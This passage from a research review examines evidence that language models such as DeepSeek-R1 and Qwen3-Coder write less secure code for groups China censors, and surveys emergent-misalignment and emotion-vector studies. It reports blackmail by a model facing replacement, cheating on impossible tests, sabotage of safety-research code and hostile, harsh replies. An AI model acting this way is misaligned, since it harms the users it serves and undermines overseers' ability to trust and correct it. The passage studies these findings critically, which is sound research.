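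Chance alone could therefore produce most of the reported rise. If the responses were independent, at least one version would reach 27.2% by chance about one time in ten. Even if Tibet has a real effect, the largest measured increase is probably an overestimate. If the real differences between versions were about as large as the random ones, the best estimate of the real rise would be roughly half the measured one, or 4 points.

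CrowdStrike could largely solve this problem with the data it already has. Its list contains 13 named organizations, such as technology companies, and 12 general contexts that it could combine with nine geopolitical settings, counting "none" as an option in each list. These add up to the total:

13 + 12 × 9 = 121

Each setting, such as "based in Tibet", would then appear in 12 versions and 3,000 responses. The simple standard error for a rate of 19% would fall to about 0.7 percentage points, so an average effect of 3 or 4 points would be clear. CrowdStrike has not published these averages or explained whether its significance tests corrected for the number of comparisons.

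### The choice of comparison

The Tibet prompt differs from the 19% baseline in two ways, because it mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system. Software for industrial equipment often relies on old, poorly protected communication protocols, which a model might imitate wherever the factory is. A proper matched pair would compare an industrial control system in Tibet with one in an unremarkable place. CrowdStrike tested prompts about industrial control systems in the United States and with no location given, but does not report those rates.

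Its list of settings also includes no obscure but politically uncontroversial place or group. Apart from the United States, the settings were Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the Islamic State. If R1 also wrote worse code for a company in Bhutan, censorship would be an unlikely explanation.

R1 wrote code for only 55% of the Falun Gong requests, which complicates the comparison. If it refused mostly the easier tasks, the remaining code would contain more flaws even if R1 did each task as well as it would for another customer. A fair comparison would use only tasks that R1 completed for both Falun Gong and the customer it is compared with.

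### An AI judge of security

CrowdStrike used another language model to score each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 randomly chosen responses in the same way, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Random errors by the judge, which has a 9% error rate, would hide part of a real difference rather than create one. If the judge classifies both secure and vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time, the measured gap is 0.91 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.82 times the true gap, so a measured gap of 8.2 points would mean a true gap of 10 points.

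The judge's errors may depend on the customer. R1 may have put the word "Tibet" in a page title or a comment, and the judge may have scored code containing it more harshly. If the judge wrongly failed an extra 10% of the secure programs for Tibet, that alone would produce a gap of about 8 points. The human check could not rule this out because it covered only 85 responses, fewer than one for each version of the prompt.

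AI judges sometimes react to identity. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers approved solutions written by women more often than those written by men, although the code was of similar quality. CrowdStrike does not mention removing customers' names before judging the code. Removing them, or attacking the finished programs to see whether they break, would remove most of the doubt.

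### Later models and other tests

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes May 2026 tests of five newer models: DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompts were almost identical to CrowdStrike's and named a financial institution in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group and a Falun Gong organization. Unlike CrowdStrike, Booz Allen also included harmless customers, such as a local restaurant.

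This could have been a good replication, but Booz Allen published code-quality figures only for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% for that customer, while the increases for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 were 20% or less. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's score improved by 18%. The samples were also small. Partly because of refusals, the researchers could score only 1,016 programs, which is seven or eight for each pairing of model and customer if they were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customers.

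The refusals did continue in DeepSeek's newer model, V4-Pro. The reasoning in one response was that Falun Gong is banned in China and that the model should not help an organization that some countries consider illegal. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese model refused the China-related versions of its sensitive tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by Hirundo. The company asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different customers, one where users log in and store a private secret. It then attacked the finished services with ready-made exploits, so the results did not depend on an AI judge. The test covered 190 services each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral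 customers.

The attacks broke into 70% of the services for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an account by the news site anoni.net. Each contractor had 190 services, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. Services for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely than those for neutral customers to let any user read everyone else's secrets. This result is closest to CrowdStrike's because the customer belongs to a movement that China censors.

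Hirundo picked this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the effect on other software is probably smaller. The company also compared the US contractor with the Chinese one in one headline result and with neutral customers in another, and changing the comparison like this makes it easier to find a striking result. A gap between American and Chinese contractors might also reflect favoritism toward one side without aversion to the other.

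Hirundo then retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. On the company's own set of 500 political questions, the share of censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. None of the three reported gaps in the code remained significant. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether political alignment causes the gaps, but another comparison still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and neutral customers. Any extra training might also have weakened the gaps, whatever its content. Retraining a second copy of the model on unrelated material would have tested this.

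All three companies have an interest in alarming results. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, Booz Allen works for the US government and calls for a ban on Chinese models, and Hirundo sells the kind of correction it tested. The measurements may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want the full data and a replication by someone with no stake in the results. As of November 1, 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's results and no response from the Qwen team. The dispute also has political consequences. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that China objected in October 2026 to a US ban on DeepSeek's products in federal civilian agencies.

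### Emergent misalignment as a possible cause

VentureBeat accused DeepSeek of "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulations, but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have unintentionally caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example behaves badly in many ways.

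Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model gave no such answers.

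The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model had apparently learned something from the assistant's deception of its users. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain tag, and it gave misaligned answers only when the tag was present. This effect could explain CrowdStrike's results only if a group's name worked like that tag.

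In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Steering the model with it increased or reduced misaligned behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests sometimes also sabotaged code for safety research. Emergent misalignment can therefore lead to bad code as well as hostile opinions.

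This explanation still does not fit R1 well. The models in these experiments learned from deception or cheating, while censorship training probably consists mostly of polite refusals and official opinions. CrowdStrike also describes the mechanism as R1 learning to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics and then responding negatively to them. Such an aversive association could make the model serve one group badly without making it deceptive or hostile in general.

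### Three other explanations

Censorship training could also weaken code more directly. A model that has learned to refuse when it reads "Falun Gong" may sometimes refuse only partly, by writing a short or careless answer. Booz Allen describes one case in which MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the requested code anyway, with six references to software packages that do not exist. A single case is weak evidence, but anyone could test this explanation with CrowdStrike's data. If it is right, the groups that R1 refuses most often should also receive the worst code when it complies.

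The association might instead come from the model's training text. Hackers have often attacked Tibetan and Uyghur organizations, so the names of these groups appear in many reports about insecure computers. R1 might predict insecure code after such a name without any negative response to the people. Hostile descriptions of the groups could matter too. When Booz Allen asked Qwen3-Coder in Chinese for a tip-line for Chinese whistleblowers, the model called Falun Gong an illegal cult that disrupts social harmony. This shows that Qwen3-Coder can reproduce official condemnation, but not that the condemnation affects the quality of its code.

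CrowdStrike's test of a smaller model makes this explanation less likely. The smaller model is a version of Llama, from the American company Meta, that was further trained on R1's responses. It often showed even stronger bias than R1. CrowdStrike does not publish a comparison with the original Llama, but if the original has no such bias, the smaller model must have picked it up from R1's responses, not from Llama's original training text.

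Finally, R1 may do worse when a prompt contains an odd and irrelevant detail. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested two other models with 18 descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, the descriptions lowered the share of correct solutions by an average of 1.54 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised it by 3.4 to 5.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, with no consistent effect on security. Irrelevant details can therefore change the correctness of a model's code by a few points in either direction, but in these two models they did not produce the pattern CrowdStrike found.

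### A test that could separate them

The explanations make different predictions about when the gap should appear:

| Explanation | Before post-training | For equally rare, uncensored names | Hostile answers to unrelated questions when the group is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | No gap | No gap | Yes |
| Spillover from censorship training | No gap | No gap | No |
| Associations in the training text | Gap | Only if the text about them is similar | No |
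| Distraction by an unusual prompt | Gap | Gap | No |

DeepSeek has published R1's base model, so researchers could run the most informative test now. They would train one copy on answers to coding requests with no political content, and a second copy on the same examples plus refusals of political questions about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. Both copies would then write the same programs for these groups and for equally rare groups that China doesn't censor. If only the second copy wrote worse code for the censored groups, censorship training would be the cause. Asking the second copy unrelated questions in the same prompts would show whether it had become misaligned more broadly.

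An easier test would use versions of R1 that are already less censored, such as R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity released in 2025. The result would be harder to interpret, because removing refusals can have side effects. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports emergent misalignment in some models that were altered to stop refusing. The paper also tests a version of Qwen that no longer refuses political questions but often still gives extremely favorable answers about the Chinese government. Since a model can stop refusing and keep its political opinions, a researcher could remove each separately to see which one affects the code.

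Researchers could also intervene inside the model while it writes code. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to Chinese government alignment in models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and describes a test of its effect on answers to 30 political questions. Researchers could suppress the same feature as the model codes. If the code for Tibetan customers improved and the code for everyone else stayed the same, the political training would be directly involved in the weaker code.

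Even that result would not test moral standing, because CrowdStrike measured only the code. Researchers could also ask R1 to divide scarce medicine among patients from different groups, then check whether the groups that get less medicine also get worse code.

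## Representations of emotion in Claude and their effect on its preferences

CrowdStrike recorded the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for each customer, but not what happened inside the model when it read the customer's name. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal responses related to emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found emotion vectors that change which tasks the model chooses and whether it cheats or makes threats. A model can therefore have internal states that could function as an aversion. They did not test whether a group's name triggers such a state.

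### How to build an emotion vector

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, including "disgusted", "contemptuous", "hateful" and "hostile". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbor who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers told Claude to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym, so that the vector would capture more than the word itself.

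The researchers then ran the stories through the model and calculated the vectors in four steps:

1. They recorded the model's internal activity at each token. For most of the study they used a layer (one of the model's successive stages of calculation) about two-thirds of the way through.
2. They averaged the activity from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then averaged the results for all stories about the same emotion.
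3. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
4. They removed patterns unrelated to emotion. To find these, they ran neutral dialogues through the model, identified the main directions in which its activity varied, and took enough of them out of each emotion vector to cover half of that variation.

A model's activity at each token consists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the average for the "disgusted" stories is (3, 1) and the average for all emotions is (1, 1). The "disgusted" vector is the difference:

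(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

If neutral text varied only in the second number, the fourth step would set that number to zero, which changes nothing here.

To see how active the vector is in a new text, the researchers compare its direction with that of the model's activity. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a new state of (2, 4), the cosine is:

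(2 × 2 + 0 × 4) / (2 × √20) ≈ 0.45

The new state therefore points partly in the "disgusted" direction. Real cosines are much smaller, because the model's activity also represents many other things. In one set of test prompts, "empathetic" had the highest average cosine of any emotion, at 0.05.

To check whether a vector built this way only detects emotional language, the researchers wrote a message in which a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, and changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, although the user was equally cheerful in both versions, so it was responding to the danger rather than to the user's words or mood.

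### Choosing between tasks

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping with a terrorist attack. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, using every pair in both orders (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions), and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. "Preference" here means only that the model gave one answer a higher probability than the other.

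They turned the answers into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. A player gains points by winning, and gains more by beating a highly rated opponent. On the usual scale, a player who is *d* points ahead has this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The average score was 1,500. Openly admitting uncertainty scored highest, at 2,885, and giving instructions for a mass casualty attack scored lowest, at 521.

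The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were as it read the description. Activities that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.74. The correlation for "blissful" was 0.71.

Next, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector while it read the descriptions of 32 of the activities, and did not steer it on the other 32. Adding "hostile" lowered the scores of the steered activities by 303 points on average, and adding "blissful" raised them by 212. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity half the time, it would choose it about 15% of the time after a loss of 303 points and about 77% of the time after a gain of 212. Across the 35 vectors tested, those with stronger correlations also had larger effects when added (*r* = 0.85).

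The steering results are good evidence that the vectors influence choices, but it is less clear that "hostile" represents the model's own response to a task. The vector was most active for helping someone stalk and harass an ex-partner, so it may represent the stalker's hostility. Harmful tasks also account for part of the correlation, which weakens to about −0.5 in the published figures when the 16 activities that the researchers classed as unsafe or misaligned are excluded. The model can also avoid a task without this response. Boring work had the second-lowest "hostile" reading of all 64 activities but scored only 1,159.

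Another problem is the strength of the steering, since the researchers added vectors at half the average size of the model's own activity. When they added "hostile" at that strength and asked the model to describe explaining science in simple terms, it ignored the science and called the user a "pathetic little worm". In the preference experiment, the model may therefore have partly lost track of what the activities were. Confusion alone can't explain the results, because "blissful" raised the scores, but the size of the effects may be a poor guide to how the model responds under normal conditions.

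The effect also extends beyond hostility. Across the 171 vectors, emotions that people would call pleasant tended to go with higher scores and unpleasant ones with lower scores, and this difference explained much of the pattern (*r* = 0.76).

### How post-training changes preferences

The researchers repeated the preference experiment on the base model, the version of Claude before post-training. The emotion vectors predicted and changed its choices much as they had in the post-trained model, so the connection between emotion and choice comes mainly from learning to predict text.

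Post-training changed how the model rated harmful tasks. The base model rated helping a fugitive evade the police about the same as scheduling meetings (1,405 and 1,400). After post-training, it rated helping the fugitive far lower than scheduling meetings (740 and 1,206). Yet the activity of the "hostile" vector as the model read about the fugitive hardly changed, from 0.022 to 0.020. The researchers scored the two versions slightly differently, so the gap between the tasks within each version is more informative than the exact scores.

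Post-training therefore taught the model to avoid a task without strengthening this negative response. Some other vector may have changed, or the avoidance may arise in later layers. But a model can learn to refuse a request without learning more hostility toward it, and this could also explain R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong.

### Disgust, contempt and anger

Other researchers have steered models toward disgust to see how the models' moral judgments change, but Sofroniew and colleagues do not discuss steering with the "disgusted" vector. They report on disgust mainly in their appendices.

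When the researchers sorted the emotion vectors into ten clusters by similarity, "disgusted" fell into a cluster of 41 emotions related to fear and shock, such as "horrified" and "alarmed". "Contemptuous", "disdainful", "scornful" and "hateful" fell into another cluster with "angry" and "hostile". Earlier research they cite found instead that disgust overlapped with anger. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that about a third of the assignments changed when the sorting began from a different random starting point. The clusters are therefore weak evidence about whether disgust is closer to fear or to anger.

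The stories also limit what the "disgusted" vector can represent. Most of the 100 topics are about personal and working life, such as a student whose roommate has been reading their journal, and none is about infection, spoiled food or a despised group. The vector may therefore be closer to outrage at bad behavior than to revulsion at contamination.

Post-training reduced the model's representation of contempt more than that of disgust. The researchers measured the activation of emotion vectors just before the model's reply to a set of prompts, many of them emotionally difficult. The average for "spiteful" fell by 0.030, the largest fall of any emotion, and "contemptuous" fell by 0.014. "Disgusted" fell by only 0.002, and "angry" hardly changed. Their example prompts cover topics such as loneliness, flattery and the model's own replacement, so these figures may not apply to prompts about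 social groups.

The most dehumanizing language in the study came from steering with anger. In a simulated company, a model strongly steered with an "angry" vector wrote to the chief executive that the company was "infested with traitors" who had betrayed American interests. This fits Giner-Sorolla and Russell's finding that angry people also liken groups to animals. But it is one transcript from a strongly steered model, and such words may only be insults, as Over argues about Nazi propaganda.

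### Blackmail, cheating and harshness

The simulated company was part of a blackmail test. The model plays an email assistant that is about to be wiped and replaced, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized too often that it was being tested. In one scenario, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector (5% of the average size of the model's activity) raised the rate to 72%, while adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%.

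Anger had a less regular effect. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding more led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so these effects depend on the particular emotion and not just on whether it is pleasant. If a group's name does set off a negative response in a model, researchers would need to know which emotion the response resembles to predict what the model will do.

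The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it. In one example, the steered model cheated while writing in a calm tone, with no sign of desperation. An emotion vector can therefore make a model's work worse without showing in what it writes. If something similar made R1's code worse for Tibetan customers, its written reasoning might not reveal it.

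The harshness tests come closest to measuring whether the model treats a person worse. Users made unlikely claims, such as that their paintings predicted the future, and the researchers rated how needlessly harsh the replies were. Adding the model's representation of "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" made the replies harsher, and so did subtracting its representation of "loving" or "calm". With "calm" subtracted, the model swore at the painter and told them they were having a mental breakdown.

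These experiments show that a negative emotion vector can lead to worse treatment. But the researchers added the vector themselves instead of letting a group's name activate it, and they didn't measure moral standing.

### Whose emotion the vectors represent

The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, of fictional characters and of the assistant that the model plays. In 16 scenarios that described two people with different emotions, mentioning either person again reactivated the vector for that person's emotion. If the "disgusted" vector became active at a group's name, it might therefore represent other people's disgust rather than the assistant's response.

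Measuring the vectors at different points in the text can help separate these possibilities. Activity at the last token before the model's reply predicted the emotion of the reply better (*r* = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). A study of aversion should therefore check whether a response to the group's name is still present just before the model answers.

The vectors track the emotion relevant at each point in the text, not a lasting mood. The researchers tried to find a direction that would track a speaker's emotion even when the conversation was about something else. The direction they found worked on dialogues like those used to build it, but in ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion. An aversive association with a group would not require a lasting mood, because the group's name could set off the same brief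 response each time it appears.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they are not evidence that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the comparison with emotion is weak even setting aside feeling. In people and animals, an emotion reorganizes attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors only change its output. This is a reason not to call a "disgusted" vector disgust, but a model could still have an aversive association.

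### Social groups as victims

None of the experiments compares how the model responds to different social groups. The only social group in the 64 activities is elderly people, who appear as victims of fraud. Another set of prompts describes guards who withhold water and medical care from refugees, and teenagers who beat an elderly man because of his religion. The researchers used these prompts to check whether the model hides its anger at injustice, and found no sign that it does.

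A researcher could easily misread a negative response near a group's name. In one result, a user asked for ways to get young people with low incomes to spend more on a game of chance. The "angry" vector was active as the model reasoned that the request would exploit them, and the model then refused. The anger was on the group's behalf. The researchers suggest that developers use such vectors as alarms, but an alarm of this kind could also go off when a model is protecting a group.

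A small change to the preference experiment could test for an aversion to certain groups. One of the 64 activities is giving emotional support to someone who is struggling. Researchers could write matched versions that differ only in the group named, then subtract the "disgusted" vector to see whether any low scores rose.

### Replications on open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameters, so outside researchers have repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download. Hong (2026) obtained the result most relevant to disgust by repeating the preference experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*. "Hostile" had a correlation of −0.71 with preference, close to the figure for Claude, but the three emotions with the most negative correlations were "repulsed", "disgusted" and "revolted". These are nearly synonyms, so they amount to one result, and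 two of them are not on Anthropic's list. The activities also included some revolting crimes, so the vectors may simply have detected those.

The steering result did not replicate in Llama. Adding the "hostile" vector raised scores by 0.7 points, and adding the "content" vector lowered them by 4.6. Only 3 of 35 vectors changed scores in the expected direction. Hong suggests that pleasant emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average, and that the effects were small because Llama's preferences are weaker than Claude's. But by Hong's figures, Llama's scores covered a range only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the steering effects were roughly 50 or more times smaller. The choice of layer may explain more of the difference. Hong steered at one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several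 middle layers and found strong effects only there.

Other replications compared the vectors with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In Claude, the main direction in which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with these ratings. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B before post-training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. These last two figures are the highest from any layer and either of two sets of stories, so they probably overstate the match.

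Finding a similar structure in a model does not show that the model uses it. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 in the model's initial representations of single tokens, before it has taken any context into account. At least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens with no emotional meaning of their own, so it is risky to infer much from a single peak at a group's name. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the match in Gemma-4-E4B was strongest at layer 16 and, with one set of stories, had almost disappeared by layer 18, so a researcher who looked for an aversion in the wrong layer could easily miss it.

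Neither replication included steering, but other researchers have steered open models toward particular emotions. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that stronger steering made eight emotions, including disgust, more noticeable in what Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 wrote.

Steering can also damage a model's output in ways that have little to do with emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), raters scored text steered toward joy at 8.45 out of 10 for coherence and text steered toward anger at 2.43. If a model wrote worse code after researchers added a "disgusted" vector, it might just have become incoherent. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a more careful method, which keeps steering weak enough for the text to stay coherent and includes random vectors for comparison. If a random vector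 of the same size made the code just as bad, disgust would not be the cause.

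## Disgust and moral judgment in people and in language models

Disgust could lower a group's moral standing by making everything its members do seem worse. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by making people feel disgusted and then asking them to judge someone's behavior. In 2026, researchers tried similar experiments on language models.

### Disgust set off by a word

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, studied people who were easy to hypnotize. They hypnotized each participant and told them to feel a flash of disgust when they read a particular word. According to The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants, this word was "often" for half of the participants. The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, some of which contained their word, and rated the behavior.

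People hypnotized to feel disgust at the word "often" judged behavior more harshly when the story describing it contained that word. The word gives no information about whether an act is wrong, so the disgust itself seems to have changed the ratings. A group's name could similarly affect a language model's moral judgments if the model has an aversive association with that name.

*Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment* uses the term "disgust as amplifier" for the view that disgust makes wrong acts seem even more wrong. This is a weaker claim than the claim that disgust can make a harmless act seem wrong.

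Other researchers have tested the amplifier view with foul smells, unpleasant tastes and film clips. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, this effect is less than 0.2 points. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

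Missing studies could explain even this small average. Suppose that disgust has no effect and that many teams test it with 50 people in each condition. Their results will vary around zero with a standard error of about 0.2. If the lowest third of the results never come to light, the rest will average 0.545 standard errors above zero:

0.545 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11

When Landy and Goodwin corrected for publication bias, the effect fell to −0.01. They consider their estimate an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have made the judgments harsher. Such corrections estimate the missing results from the available ones, so they can't prove the effect is exactly zero.

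Later research has not settled whether disgust affects moral judgment. Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, cite studies from 2016, 2020 and 2021 among those that cast doubt on whether the effect replicates, is specific to disgust or exists at all.

There is better evidence that easily disgusted people are harsher moral judges in general. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral judgment. But *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that disgust sensitivity predicts nonmoral judgments too, so some people may simply react strongly to everything. A lasting trait may also work differently from a passing feeling. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions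 about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* reports very little evidence that the two have comparable effects. Steering a model resembles inducing a passing feeling, so the near-zero result from the meta-analysis is a fairer human comparison than the trait correlation.

### Acting disgusted and steering toward disgust

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave language models versions of classic experiments on emotion and decision-making (*Sparks of Rationality*, 2026). They used open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, and did most of their analysis on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They induced emotions in two ways.

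The researchers either told the model to pretend to be a person who feels a given emotion, usually with examples, or steered it with emotion vectors they built from text that people had labeled by emotion.

Telling a model to act afraid and steering it toward fear had different effects on the models' written reasoning. In one moral question, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and saving either three or five. The second option is better whatever happens. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act afraid, it correctly calculated that this option would save 3.5 lives on average. It still chose to save one life, because it was following the instruction and decided that a frightened person might prefer certainty. When they steered the larger Qwen3-8B toward fear during a question about money, it wrote "I'm shaking" and lost track of the question.

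The methods can also have opposite effects. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price it would accept for everyday objects, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay.

| Condition | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Told to act disgusted | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Steered toward disgust | $4.12 | $10.14 |

In a well-known experiment, disgust lowered people's buying and selling prices. Instructing the model to act disgusted also lowered both prices, but steering it toward disgust raised the buying price. The instructions may lead the model to use what it has read about disgusted people, including the results of psychology experiments. An aversion learned in training would work without such instructions, so steering imitates it better.

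### Condemnation and perceived harm

For the moral judgment experiment, Tak and colleagues combined Wheatley and Haidt's six stories with others about cruelty, cheating, dishonesty and impurity. In one story, a man cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. The models rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with five statements about each story. The condemnation score was the average of the ratings for wrongness and punishment, and the harm score was the average of those for harm and bad consequences.

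Disgust raised condemnation overall, whether the researchers told the models to act disgusted or steered them. The models still condemned the acts they considered more harmful more strongly, especially when they reasoned before answering. Suppose, for illustration, that a neutral model's scores follow this rule:

condemnation = 1 + 0.7 × harm

An act with a harm score of 2 then gets 2.4 for condemnation, and an act with a harm score of 4 gets 3.8. If disgust adds 0.4 to every condemnation score, these become 2.8 and 4.2, so both judgments are harsher but the gap between them is still 1.4.

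According to one theory, disgust makes people condemn an act by making it seem more harmful. If that were the whole explanation, disgust would raise the harm and condemnation scores together, and the relationship between them would not change. Tak and colleagues describe mainly an increase in condemnation, which suggests that disgust also had an effect apart from perceived harm, but they did not run a mediation analysis to test this.

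Tak and colleagues also compared disgust only with a neutral condition, so another unpleasant emotion might have had the same effect. In a separate set of stories about negligence and other wrongdoing, steering Qwen3-4B toward anger led it to recommend harsher punishment. The vectors also may not represent distinct emotions. Steering toward anger made the model recommend more help for people in financial hardship, whereas angry people recommend less. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger vector may include moral outrage, possibly on behalf of the person in need.

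The model may also have learned from its training text that disgust is supposed to make people judge more harshly. Wheatley and Haidt's result is famous, and far more writing probably repeats it than discusses the correction for publication bias. Tak and colleagues raise the same possibility for another of their experiments, in which disgust made models reject more unfair offers of money. Using new stories would not fully solve the problem, because a model could apply the general idea to them. Steering reduces the problem, but a disgust vector could still activate the same idea.

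### Disgust felt by the person who acts

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, varied the emotion of the person in the story rather than the judge's. They took 4,678 short descriptions of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then wrote two versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, the narrator felt joy in one version and remorse in the other about "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

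The negative emotions lowered the average rating by 1.15 points for Qwen-3-8B, 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.24 for GPT-5.1, but raised it slightly for two other models. Anger and disgust generally lowered ratings, while remorse raised them. In a second set of claims about what people deserve, disgust lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.38 points, and anger lowered them by 1.08.

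These changes may not be errors, because a narrator's disgust can reveal a motive. For example, someone who refuses to eat with a relative out of disgust has behaved differently from someone who refuses out of fear. The models were also instructed to consider how much the emotion changed the acceptability of the act, which suggested that there was a difference to find.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not respond to emotions in the same systematic way as language models, but they base this on only four people, who each rated 100 situations. Adding a negative emotion changed each person's average rating by −0.26, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.85 points. The mean change is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 1.0 if the four raters are treated as a random sample. The human results therefore differ clearly from Qwen-3-8B's drop of 1.15 points, but not from GPT-5.1's drop of 0.24.

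### Unpleasant stories before an unrelated question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used a method closer to that of the human experiments with smells and film clips. They placed a short story or picture before an unrelated moral question. The stories addressed the model as "you" and were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve at a train station.

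In one experiment, four models judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to "wrong".

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

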